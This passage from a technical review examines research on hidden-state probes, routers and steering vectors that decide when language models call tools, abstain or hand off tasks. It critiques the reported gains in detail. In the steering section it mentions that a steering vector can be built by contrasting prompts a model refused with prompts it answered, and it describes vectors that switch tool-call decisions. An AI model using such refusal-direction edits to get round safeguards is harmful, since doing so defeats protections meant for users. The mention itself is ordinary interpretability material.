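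For the Qwen models, written reasoning scored nearly as well as Probe&Prefill. Qwen3-4B scored 83.4 per cent with 1,024 calls when it reasoned first, and 84.8 per cent with 1,026 calls under Probe&Prefill at τ = 0.7. Qwen3-14B scored 92.0 per cent with 1,589 calls when it reasoned first, and 94.1 per cent with 1,509 calls under Probe&Prefill. Sun and colleagues call reasoning about tool necessity largely superficial, which seems too strong for a gap of one or two points. The probe's clearer advantage is that it needs no extra tokens. Reasoning could still be partly a justification of a choice the model has already made. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines this possibility by testing whether activations early in a reasoning model's output track the action it later takes.

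### Why the Llama models ignored the sentence

The choice of threshold made little difference for Llama-3.3-70B. As τ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804, and its accuracy stayed between 88.3 and 89.2 per cent. Its gain of 5.2 points over the default therefore can't come from the probe's decisions. Starting the reply with either sentence seems to help this model.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the inserted sentence lowers accuracy. At τ = 0.1 the program recommends a tool for most tasks, yet accuracy was already down to 69.2 per cent, 10 points below the default. A hard prefill at the same threshold gave 79.9 per cent. So most of this model's loss comes from how the program passes on the decision, and the probe may be fine (its AUROC was 0.93).

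Sun and colleagues attribute the behaviour to poor instruction following but did not test that explanation. Their results on chained tasks suggest it is incomplete. The 70B model made 1,856 calls on these tasks at τ = 0.1 and 1,074 at τ = 0.9, so it can respond to the sentence. Its accuracy rose from 62.4 per cent by default to about 80 per cent at the lower thresholds, because it had been making too few calls. A prompt that made tool use mandatory raised accuracy to 77.8 per cent.

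A hard prefill restores control over the number of calls but can reduce accuracy. With Llama-3.3-70B on the single-step tasks, accuracy was 79.0 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 56.0 per cent at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.9 the model made 366 calls and scored 33.9 per cent, below the 54.8 per cent it scored with no calls when it could reason in writing. Forcing the reply to begin with the final answer probably prevents the model from working it out first. The Qwen models also generally did better with the soft version, which let them override the probe when it was wrong.

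### Is the hidden state needed?

Asking the model how confident it is, or reading its output probabilities, would be simpler than training a probe. Sun and colleagues compared these options on Qwen3-4B, using the same inserted sentences so that only the source of the score differed. The first score is the probability the model assigns to "No" when asked whether it can solve the task without tools. The second is the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the model reports when asked. The third is the probability that the first generated token opens a tool call. Each cell below gives accuracy and calls per task, and the columns group settings with roughly similar numbers of calls.

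| Source of the score | Most calls | Middle | Fewest calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 90.4% at 0.76 | 88.5% at 0.58 | 84.8% at 0.46 |
| Asking whether it can solve the task | 87.1% at 0.76 | 85.5% at 0.62 | 81.4% at 0.50 |
| Stated confidence | 89.5% at 1.03 | No such setting | 82.4% at 0.52 |
| First-token probability | 85.6% at 0.76 | 82.9% at 0.60 | 78.4% at 0.45 |

The last row is close to a pure threshold correction, since it keeps the model's own score and moves only the threshold. It trails the probe by about 5 or 6 points, so a misplaced threshold doesn't fully explain this model's inclination to call. Asking the model directly trails the probe by about 3 points and needs no labelled tasks. Stated confidence gave few usable settings because so many of the model's replies had the same value. At the most aggressive thresholds the probe loses its lead. It scored 74.7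 per cent with 0.29 calls per task, while the other methods scored between 75.2 and 78.2 per cent with slightly more calls.

The probe might also be detecting little more than whether a task looks hard. To check, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe to separate the benchmark's easy tasks from its hard ones, regardless of how the model had done on them. At τ = 0.7, the second probe gave 82.2 per cent accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, compared with 84.8 per cent and 0.46 for the original. At τ = 0.3, it gave 85.5 per cent with 0.64 calls, which is lower accuracy and more calls than the original probe at τ = 0.5.

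Labels based on the model's own failures are therefore useful, though part of their advantage may come from the larger training set (900 tasks versus 600, with no medium tasks in the smaller set). The comparison also doesn't show how much either probe's success depends on the hidden state. A request for a custom hash or the rules of a fictional game is recognisable from its wording, so a classifier that reads only the prompt might do well on this benchmark. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the probe to be independent of such surface cues.

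The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker than it appears in the paper's summary. With Qwen3-4B and a search tool, Sun and colleagues report 20 to 56 per cent fewer searches with no loss of accuracy on public question sets. But on Natural Questions, one of the six sets, searches fell by only 6 per cent and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Sun and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each set after seeing the test results.

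On HotpotQA, where questions require combining two facts, the probe cut searches from 802 to 404 and accuracy rose from 26.0 to 28.8 per cent. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches to 367 with accuracy unchanged. The probe answered only seven more of the 250 questions correctly than that prompt did.

### Web search on TriviaQA

Ghasemabadi and colleagues tested a rule outside the model that triggered a web search when their capability head gave the model's answer to a trivia question a low score. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the task score rose from 0.292 to 0.756, and the number of searches rose from 67 to 518.

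The scoring makes this result look better than it is. The paper also reports that the untouched model failed to search on 708 questions that needed it, compared with 244 with the head. In all ten rows of results (five models, each with and without the head), the score equals 1 − (missed searches / 1,000), as it would if there were 1,000 questions and every search counted as a correct answer. On this measure, a program that always searched would score 1.0 without any head.

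Real searches sometimes fail, and they take time and money. If a search led to the right answer 80 per cent of the time, the 4B system with the head would score about 0.65, and searching every time would score 0.80. The argument for using the head would then be the time and money saved by avoiding searches, which the task score doesn't include.

The head can still help by picking out the questions that need a search. Random picks would have an average precision (the share of searches that were needed) equal to the share of all questions that need a search, which is one minus the model's accuracy without tools. The last column of the table shows the results for random picks under the same scoring, with as many searches as the head made.

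| Model | Questions needing a search | Precision, model's own calls | Precision, head's calls | Score with head | Score with random searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 91.0% | 87.1% | 0.756 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.4% | 72.7% | 75.5% | 0.778 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.7% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 0.858 | 0.738 |
| Gemma-4B | 57.3% | 71.5% | 77.1% | 0.921 | 0.782 |
| Gemma-4B, thinking | 55.3% | 79.6% | 80.7% | 0.902 | 0.762 |

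The head beats random selection by 7 to 14 points, so it identifies questions the model can't answer. But for Qwen3-VL-4B, searching on 518 randomly chosen questions would have raised the score from 0.292 to 0.629, so nearly three quarters of the improvement comes from searching more often. The head's share may be even smaller, because the number of questions that needed a search is 695 when calculated from the head's calls, precision and missed searches, but 769 when calculated from the model's accuracy without tools.

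Gemma-4B provides better evidence because the head barely changed how often the model searched, from 608 times to 620. Missed searches fell from 138 to 79 and precision rose, a modest gain that came from better choices about when to search. However, TriviaQA is one of the 15 sources in the head's training mixture, so the experiment shows how the head performs on a familiar kind of question.

### Asking for a missing detail

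A tool call can also be wrong because the user left something out or because no available tool fits. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built the *When2Call* benchmark for these cases, and the resolution head's training requests also come from it. They started with requests that people had written for particular tools and kept only those that can't be answered without a tool. The unchanged requests are the cases where the model should call the tool. A language model rewrote each request without a required detail, for cases where the model should ask a question, and wrote a related request that the tool can't fulfil, for cases where the model should decline. The test set has 1,295 requests that need a call, 1,062 that need a question and 1,295 that the model should decline.

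Models available at the time did poorly, and size didn't help much. Qwen2.5 scored 48.9 per cent with 3 billion parameters and 49.2 per cent with 72 billion. When the prompt offered no tools, Llama-3.1-8B preferred a tool call on 67 per cent of requests.

Ghasemabadi and colleagues compared their resolution head with the unmodified model's choices on this benchmark. For Qwen-VL-2B, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 65.1 per cent and F1 from 37.3 to 49.0. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy rose from 57.9 to 69.5 per cent and F1 from 43.5 to 54.5. They call the improvement consistent, but they chose these two models as examples of substantial gains, so other models may gain less or nothing.

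The F1 figures are lower than the accuracies, probably because of how the benchmark averages them. Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the four kinds of response. One of these, answering directly, is never correct on this benchmark, so its F1 is zero for any model that ever chooses it, and the highest possible mean is then 75. Dividing the 2B model's 49.0 by 0.75 gives 65.3, almost exactly its accuracy.

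Gains of 12 points are substantial, but the head was trained on When2Call's training set and the untouched model was not. The head may also benefit from recognising a language model's style, because a language model wrote the requests that should lead to a question or a refusal, while those that should lead to a tool call keep their original wording. A classifier trained on the request text alone would show how much this matters.

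When2Call's training set, like its test set, contains no requests that should be answered directly, so the head has no clear examples of when to give all three interventions a low score. The head's results on this benchmark therefore don't show whether it would prevent needless tool calls, the problem that Probe&Prefill addresses.

For ambiguous questions, a second prompt may partly replace a control head. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) asked models to answer questions and, separately, to judge whether the same questions were ambiguous. The models recognised ambiguity but rarely asked for clarification when answering. A program could therefore ask for the judgement first and request the missing detail from the user whenever the model judges the question ambiguous. This requires an extra pass through the model but no training, so it would be a natural baseline for a head that decides when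 to ask.

### Declining to answer

When a model has to answer from a given text, the main reason to abstain is that the text doesn't contain the answer. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, 2026) detects this with a simple head. Its vector d is the average hidden state for texts that contain the answer minus the average for texts that don't. The score for a new question with hidden state h is d·h, and the program abstains when the score is low. On four question sets with human labels, this gave the right decision for Qwen2.5-7B about 83 per cent of the time. It did better than asking the model whether the text was sufficient, even when d came from a different question set.

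A system can also withhold answers that are probably wrong for other reasons. How much a head helps then depends on how many answers the system can withhold. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, described earlier, reports that a system that answered 70 of every 100 questions gave about five wrong answers with the probe and about eight without it. When the system answered 95 of every 100, the difference was within noise. A builder who can withhold only a few answers would have little reason to add this probe.

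## Deciding when to hand a task to a stronger model

A system can also respond to a low score by handing the task to a stronger, more expensive model. This is called routing. The head then only has to predict whether the small model's answer is good enough.

### Why an imperfect router can pay

Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per task and a large one 10 cents. Of 100 tasks, both models solve 55, only the large one solves 25, only the small one solves 5, and neither solves 15. The router runs the small model first and hands the task to the large one if the head's score is below a cut-off. At a low cut-off, it hands over 80 per cent of the tasks the small model got wrong and 20 per cent of those it got right. A higher cut-off raises these shares to 90 and 35 per cent.

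| Policy | Tasks for the large model | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0 | 60 | $1.00 |
| Router, low cut-off | 44 | 79 | $5.40 |
| Router, high cut-off | 57 | 80.75 | $6.70 |
| Random choice of 57 tasks | 57 | 71.4 | $6.70 |
| Perfect router | 25 | 85 | $3.50 |
| Large model only | 100 | 80 | $10.00 |

If the router hands over a share t of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, the expected number of right answers is 60 + 25t − 5f, assuming it catches errors equally well whether or not the large model can fix them. Handing over a right answer does little harm beyond the cost, because the large model also solves 55 of the 60 tasks already answered correctly. A router can therefore do this well with an AUROC of only about 0.83, roughly what these two cut-offs imply.

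At the high cut-off, the system solves more tasks than the large model alone. It gains 3.25 tasks by keeping 65 per cent of the 5 that only the small model solves, and loses 2.5 by missing 10 per cent of the 25 that only the large model solves. It costs less than using the large model alone if it hands over fewer than 90 per cent of tasks. If the small model cost half as much as the large one, that limit would be 50 per cent.

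### The capability head as a router

Ghasemabadi and colleagues tested their capability head on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 multi-step tasks in phone apps. At each step, the head determined whether the system kept the small model's output or called the large model.

| Small and large model | Score, small alone | Score, large alone | Score, routed | Large-model calls, alone and routed | Paid cost, alone and routed |
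|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B and 32B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 3,595 and 300 | $2.70 and $0.25 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 2,854 and 470 | $1.49 and $0.21 |

Paid cost fell by 90.7 per cent for the first pair and 85.8 per cent for the second. The first pair's lead over its large model is only two or three tasks out of 116, and Ghasemabadi and colleagues give one score per system, without intervals or repeated runs. With that many tasks, a score near 0.6 is uncertain by about ±0.09. The safer conclusion is that the routed systems came close to their large models with far fewer paid calls.

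The savings also depend on running the small model locally for free. If the 4B model cost an eighth as much per token as the 32B one, in proportion to its size, its 15.7 million tokens would add about $0.35, and the saving would fall to about 78 per cent. On the same basis, the second pair would save about 60 per cent. The experiment also didn't test calling the large model on a fixed schedule. The first system called the large model about once for every twelve calls to the small one, and a fixed schedule at that rate might also have rescued some stuck attempts.

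Six other benchmarks cover charts, mathematics with figures, finding items on a screen, facts about images, and academic questions. Across seven pairs of models, the head cut the total amount paid by 27 to 53 per cent. The last column below shows the score random hand-offs would get for the same money.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Routed | Share of large model's cost | Random hand-offs |
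|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B and 27B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 55% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 47% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B thinking and 32B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 73% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B and 32B | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 53% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B thinking and 32B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 56% | 0.63 |
| Gemma, 4B and 31B | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 73% | 0.65 |
| Gemma, 4B thinking and 31B | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 69% | 0.65 |

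The head beats random hand-offs by two to four points in every pair. Some of this gain may come from recognising which benchmark a task belongs to. On the screen task, the ordinary 4B Qwen3-VL model scored 0.54, while the 32B model scored 0.52 and cost $6.48. A rule that used the small model for that benchmark and the large one for the rest would have scored 0.67 overall for $8.69. The head achieved the same rounded score for $7.98. The rule relies on hindsight, but it doesn't require access to hidden states.

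On the same benchmark, the routed system scored 0.57, more than either model alone, so the head must have kept some answers that only the small model got right.

### Handing over after 200 tokens

Ghasemabadi and colleagues also routed tasks with thinking-mode models after 200 generated tokens, instead of waiting for the small model's full answer. Each cell gives the average score and the total paid cost.

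| Small model | Large model alone | Head reads full answer | Same head, first 200 tokens | Head trained on 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.67, $15.19 | 0.65, $11.06 | 0.59, $7.31 | 0.65, $11.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.67, $15.13 | 0.66, $8.40 | 0.65, $7.86 | 0.65, $9.38 |
| Gemma-4B | 0.70, $4.21 | 0.67, $2.89 | 0.63, $1.78 | 0.68, $2.88 |

With a head trained for the purpose, deciding early lowers the score by at most one point and raises spending on paid calls by up to 12 per cent. These figures don't include the time saved by stopping the small model early, since its tokens count as free.

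The averages make deciding early look somewhat better than it is. On MMLU-Pro, the academic test, all three early routers scored 5 to 6 points higher than the routers that read full answers, and also beat the large models. The paper doesn't explain why less information should help. On the remaining benchmarks, deciding early lowered scores by between one and two points on average, and the 4B Qwen model lost six points on charts.

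### Asking the model, or reading its confidence

The simplest alternative to a head is to instruct the small model not to answer when it is unsure. Ghasemabadi and colleagues tried this with the 9B and 27B Qwen3.5 models. The small model withheld an answer on only 4 of 1,581 screen tasks and 28 of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, so the scores stayed at 0.47 and 0.70, compared with 0.64 and 0.78 with the head.

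They also examined the model's average token probability over the last 100 tokens of its answer. On the screen tasks, the distributions of this probability for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, while the head separated right answers from wrong ones much better. They show this in a plot but don't report an AUROC, and they don't use the probability to route tasks.

An average over many tokens can hide the few that matter. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 95 are routine words or formatting with a probability of 0.99 and the other five give the screen position. The average is 0.966 if those five each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.988 if they each have 0.95. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) lists other ways to combine token probabilities, all based on −log p. The sum grows with the length of the answer, and the mean has the problem just described. A high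 quantile depends only on the least certain tokens. The 97th percentile of −log p separates the two cases much more clearly, at 0.69 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

### A margin that works

The model's own scores do much better in the experiments on Large Decision Models. Chen and colleagues had a model choose among lettered options in a single pass. Their router compares the two most probable options:

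margin = log p₁ − log p₂

If the margin is below a threshold, the untuned version of the same model answers again with written reasoning. The stronger option is therefore more computation rather than a larger model. The threshold was chosen to send 30 per cent of a separate validation set to reasoning. The single-pass model was tuned with LoRA, so it isn't a frozen backbone, but the router needs no training of its own.

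On three development sets, the router recovered 66 to 140 per cent of the accuracy that reasoning adds, with a median of 92 per cent. It generated 27 to 58 per cent of the tokens needed to reason on every question. Sending the same number of questions at random recovered only 20 to 35 per cent of that gain. The table shows some individual results, including tests not used to set the threshold.

| Model and test | Single pass | Margin router | Random hand-offs | Always reasoning | Router's share of reasoning tokens |
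|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, multiple choice | 71.9% | 76.2% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, newly written rules | 66.8% | 85.2% | 77.7% | 92.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, newly written rules | 78.2% | 96.1% | 85.1% | 97.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, human-labelled test | 77.0% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 76.0% | 80% |

The first row is another case of a routed system beating its stronger option, because reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. The last row shows the limit of any router of this kind, since reasoning lowered accuracy on that test and the extra tokens brought no benefit.

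Chen and colleagues counted only generated tokens and didn't measure the router's running time. For Gemma-4-31B, the median time was 0.04 seconds for a single pass and 7.38 seconds for reasoning. If time is proportional to the number of tokens, a router that generates 46 per cent as many tokens as reasoning on every question, as Gemma's did on the multiple-choice set, would take roughly 3.4 seconds per question on average.

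They also trained the 9B model to recognise when it needed to reason. They ran an earlier version on 10,331 questions that reasoning gets right, and it got about 14 per cent wrong. They then retrained the model with an extra option, "needs step-by-step reasoning", as the correct choice for the questions it had got wrong, and used the probability of that option as the routing score. On four of five test sets, the result was within 0.7 points of the margin router's, and every interval for the difference included zero. On the fifth, the newly written rules, the learned score led by 2.1 points, but it sent 48 per cent of questions to reasoning, compared with the margin router's 43. Sending another 5 per cent of questions to reasoning at random would have added about 0.6 points, and sending the least certain ones would probably have added more, so the extra reasoning explains part of the lead.

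### Why the two sets of results differ

The self-switching prompt and the extra option require nearly the same judgement from the model. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues read the option's probability and chose their own threshold. When they sent a question to reasoning only if the extra option was the model's top choice, the router used reasoning on 10 to 14 per cent of questions in two of the development sets. On the newly written rules, its accuracy fell from 87.3 to 80.4 per cent. In a single run on those rules, a model that saw the option but wasn't trained on it reached 87.7 per cent. The self-switching prompt may have failed, as many yes-or-no answers do, because the threshold was badly placed even though the underlying score was usable. Reading the probability the model assigns to declining on the screen tasks would test this.

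The answer format also matters. With lettered options, the model answers with a single token, and the margin compares the right answer with the strongest alternative. A screen position takes several tokens and has no short list of alternatives. After written reasoning, the final tokens may just repeat a conclusion the model has already reached, so their probability could be high even when the reasoning went wrong.

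Even for lettered options, the result depends on whether the cut-off is set on the top option's probability or on its logit margin over the runner-up. The untuned Gemma-4-31B gave its top option a probability of at least 0.99 on 99.4 per cent of questions. With two options, margins of 5 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.999994. Both measures rank the two answers in the same order, but a probability cut-off such as 0.95 would accept both, and rounding could make their probabilities equal. A margin cut-off between 5 and 12 would accept only the second.

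A probe's advantage can also shrink when the simple baseline is fitted too. On a different task, predicting which physics questions expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.727 for a fitted entropy score. The hidden-state probe scored 0.033 higher, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. For multiple-choice decisions, a builder should therefore try the margin first. The case for a head is stronger for long free-form answers, though the evidence from Ghasemabadi and colleagues would be more convincing if they had also routed tasks with a fitted confidence score.

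### Routers that read only the question

Many routers use the text of the question rather than a model's hidden states or output probabilities. They turn the text into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings, and predict from past results which model will succeed. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a router with one that reads the small model's hidden states. The hidden-state router had an AUROC of 0.69 on familiar tasks and 0.65 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.59 and 0.55 for the embedding router.

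The effect on the whole system was smaller. When the router could make only a few calls to the large model, the hidden-state router averaged 78.0 on familiar tasks, against 76.1 for the best alternative, and 60.9 on unfamiliar tasks, against 58.6. A confidence margin had an AUROC of only 0.52 on familiar tasks and 0.47 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. These low values fit poorly with the results of Chen and colleagues, possibly because the margin was not taken from the option letter.

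A head on one model can also predict whether another model will answer correctly. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) passed each question through an open-weight model and used its hidden states to predict which of several candidate models, including closed ones, would answer correctly. It compared this method with routers based on text embeddings in three pools of candidates. Accuracy gains in the table are relative to the best single model in each pool.

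| Pool | Best single model | AUROC, best text router | AUROC, hidden states | Gain, best text router | Gain, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 65.4% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 8.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Small models | 71.2% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Mixed sizes | 82.2% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |

In the mixed pool, the largest lead in AUROC produced almost no gain in accuracy over the text router. The models all answered the same 52 per cent of questions correctly and all failed on another 13 per cent, so the choice of model could affect accuracy on only about a third of the questions.

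In several cases, another model's hidden states predicted a candidate model's success better than the candidate's own did. This weakens the idea that these heads rely mainly on information about a model's limits found only in its own hidden states. Much of the signal must concern the question itself, which another capable model's hidden states can also capture.

Text routers are weak partly because of what their embeddings represent. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same routing rules on a text embedding and on a hidden state from Qwen2.5-7B. One simple rule looks up the 100 most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, after a deduction for cost. With the text embedding, about 96 per cent of those neighbours came from the same dataset as the question, so the rule mostly matched models to datasets. When that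 dataset was removed from the training data, the neighbours came from other datasets with a similar topic or format, and the rule did no better than always using one model. On the RouterBench collection, its utility (reward minus weighted cost) was 0.662 with the text embedding and 0.701 with the hidden state.

A router may not need embeddings for familiar questions. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) reports 76.4 per cent routing accuracy with 128 regular expressions (simple text patterns), compared with 74.9 to 76.4 per cent for routers with neural text encoders. If a head that reads hidden states outperforms an embedding-based router, that is therefore weak evidence that it needs hidden states, unless it was also tested against simple text patterns.

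Hidden states also predict errors better than other routing signals on questions with images. *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen probe with six other routers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on the academic test MMMU and 0.82 on A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions about pictures, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for the best other routers. Replacing the picture with a caption lowered the model's accuracy on A-OKVQA from 78.8 to 68.7 per cent but raised the probe's AUROC to 0.85. Errors in reading an image seem to be harder to detect from the hidden state than errors in reading text.

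### Predicting the price as well

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to estimate each candidate model's chance of success and matched the best single model's accuracy at up to 70 per cent lower cost. The cost of a hand-off depends on how much the chosen model writes. Most routers assume one typical cost per model, but the length of a reasoning model's output can vary more than tenfold between questions.

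*Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) used the hidden states of one small frozen model to predict the success and output length of five candidate models. The router picks the model with the highest value of V·p − c, where V is the value of a right answer, p is the predicted chance of success and c is the predicted cost. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 cent. A model with p = 0.7 and c = 0.1 cents scores 0.6, and one with p = 0.9 and c = 0.5 cents scores 0.4, so the router picks the first. If the second model's answer is predicted to be half its usual length, its cost falls to 0.25 cents and its score rises to 0.65, so the router picks the second instead.

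On eight of nine datasets, these length predictions cut spending by 9 to 33 per cent at the same accuracy, compared with pricing each model at its median answer length. Knowing every cost exactly would have saved 29 to 61 per cent. On most of the mathematics and code sets, harder problems have longer answers, so the predicted chance of success gave nearly the same saving without a separate length probe. On BigCodeBench, where solutions are short and similar in length, the probe gave no measurable saving, and even knowing the exact costs would have saved only 10 per cent.

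The saving from predicting costs depends heavily on having a cheap model that solves many of the tasks. On the programming set LiveCodeBench, the cheapest candidate, gpt-oss-20B at low reasoning effort, solved 52 per cent of problems alone. When Milios and Pal removed it from the pool, the saving fell from 27.8 to 6.5 per cent.

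## Modules that write back into the activations

A head that only reads hidden states can choose between actions, but the backbone writes every word of the answer. If a proof has a gap, the head can withhold the proof or send the problem to a stronger model, but it can't fill the gap. To change the text without changing the stored weights, a module has to alter the hidden states as the model runs.

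The simplest such module is a steering vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a fixed direction and α sets its strength. A common way to get v is to average the hidden states for each of two sets of prompts, such as prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, and subtract one average from the other.

A low-rank correction depends on the current state:

h′ = h + γ·U·D·LN(h)

LN (layer normalization) rescales the state, D compresses it to a few numbers, U expands them back to full width, and γ sets the strength. U and D are thin matrices like LoRA's, but their product acts between layers and doesn't change any weight matrix.

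A gated correction acts only when needed:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The score w·h + b has the same form as in the simplest control head. The module adds v in proportion to the score when the score is positive, and adds nothing otherwise.

Inference-time intervention, a method from 2023, shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along directions associated with true answers. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), from 2024, learns its edits. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two versions. LoReFT edits hidden states within a low-rank subspace, and ReFT-r1 learns a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

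### How an added vector moves an answer

In the toy example from the first section, h was (2, 1), u was (2, −1) and the margin was 3, so the answer was YES. Let v be (−1, 1). Then u·v is −3, and the new margin is

m′ = u·(h + αv) = m + α(u·v) = 3 − 3α

With α = 0.5, the state becomes (1.5, 1.5) and the margin is 1.5, so the answer is still YES. With α = 2, the state becomes (0, 3) and the margin is −3, so the answer changes to NO. If v were (1, 2), u·v would be 0 and no value of α would change the answer.

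A fixed vector added to this final state moves every margin by the same amount. For a yes-or-no question, this is equivalent to moving the cut-off, so it can't improve the ranking. A gated correction can improve the ranking because the amount it adds varies with h. A fixed vector added at an earlier layer can too, since the remaining layers may respond to it differently on different prompts.

Steering the last prompt token at the last layer also changes only the scores for the first generated token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to redirect a weather request from the tool get_weather to get_news. Both names start with the token "get", so the model still goes on to write get_weather. An edit at an earlier layer can influence later tokens too, because they attend to the altered position.

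### Why a direction that predicts may not steer

A probe could separate valid from invalid items perfectly along the direction (1, 2), and adding that direction would still leave the toy margin where it was. In a real network, the effect of a vector depends on all the layers after it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split that effect into three factors. For a small push along v, the change in the total probability of the tokens that express a concept is approximately

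σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

J describes how the output logits respond to small changes in h, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the current total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.01 when q is 0.0001. The third, alignment, is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

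Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent, low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent, and low alignment could make the vector suppress its own concept. The best direction for a concept also varied widely between contexts. When they restricted linear probes to directions with high capacity, the median steering score rose by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

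Accuracy hardly fell because many different directions can detect the same thing. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports two directions that each separated fake from real cases almost perfectly but were nearly perpendicular. Neither was close to the direction used for intervention.

A weak probe is an especially poor guide to steering. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, even though the first score was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. But a good score doesn't guarantee that a direction will steer the model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found two equally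 predictive directions at the same layer that differed sharply in whether they changed behaviour.

Some probe directions do affect the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction found by a truth probe changed the model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements, compared with 0.7 per cent for a few random features.

### A vector that controls tool calls

Gong and colleagues provide the most detailed causal evidence about the decision to call a tool, which control heads are also used to make. They built pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept 500 pairs in which Qwen3-8B started a tool call for one verb and ordinary text for the other. To locate the decision, they copied hidden states from the tool-call runs into the text runs, one layer and position at a time. Copying the state of the last prompt token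 at layer 24 produced a tool call on every held-out prompt that had originally led to text. The tool-call vector is the average difference between the tool-call and text states at that layer and position, over 300 pairs.

On held-out pairs, the logit of the token that opens a tool call averaged 32.28 for "write" prompts and 25.11 for "discuss" prompts. Adding the vector raised the "discuss" average to 32.50, and subtracting it lowered the "write" average to 24.80. Both changes slightly exceed the original gap of 7.17, and the model's decision switched on every prompt.

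The vector also worked outside coding, though less completely in realistic conversations:

| Test of the coding vector on Qwen3-8B | Adding it started a call | Subtracting it prevented a call |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, database and email prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Long telecom support conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests without an action verb | Not reported | 93.1% |

For the first row, Gong and colleagues adjusted the vector's length using examples from each new domain. In the support conversations, which had 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools, a random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5 per cent of decisions. The researchers repeated the procedure on six other models, finding a separate vector for each. The effect was weakest on Granite-3.3-8B, where the vector switched 43.0 per cent of decisions in the new domains and prevented 35.5 per cent of calls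 on requests without an action verb.

Verbs like "discuss" suppress tool calls, and one effect of the vector is to cancel this suppression. When Gong and colleagues silenced the five internal features that contributed most to it, Qwen3-8B called a tool on 25.5 per cent of "discuss" prompts.

None of this makes the decisions better. Gong and colleagues didn't test whether the calls used the right tool, had valid arguments or completed the task, and adding the vector to every prompt would mostly raise the number of calls. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), increasing the strength of a similar vector raised the call rate from near zero to near one in five models.

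To improve decisions, a system also has to know when to add the vector and when to subtract it. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe for this. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 on a tool-use benchmark rose from 0.18 to 0.50 while the false positive rate fell from 0.15 to 0.05. Pushing the model towards tool calls on every input would probably raise false positives, so the probe must be selecting usefully. The same probe could instead trigger a prefilled sentence, which is simpler, so the vector is worth having only if it works better than that.

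### A low-rank correction compared with LoRA

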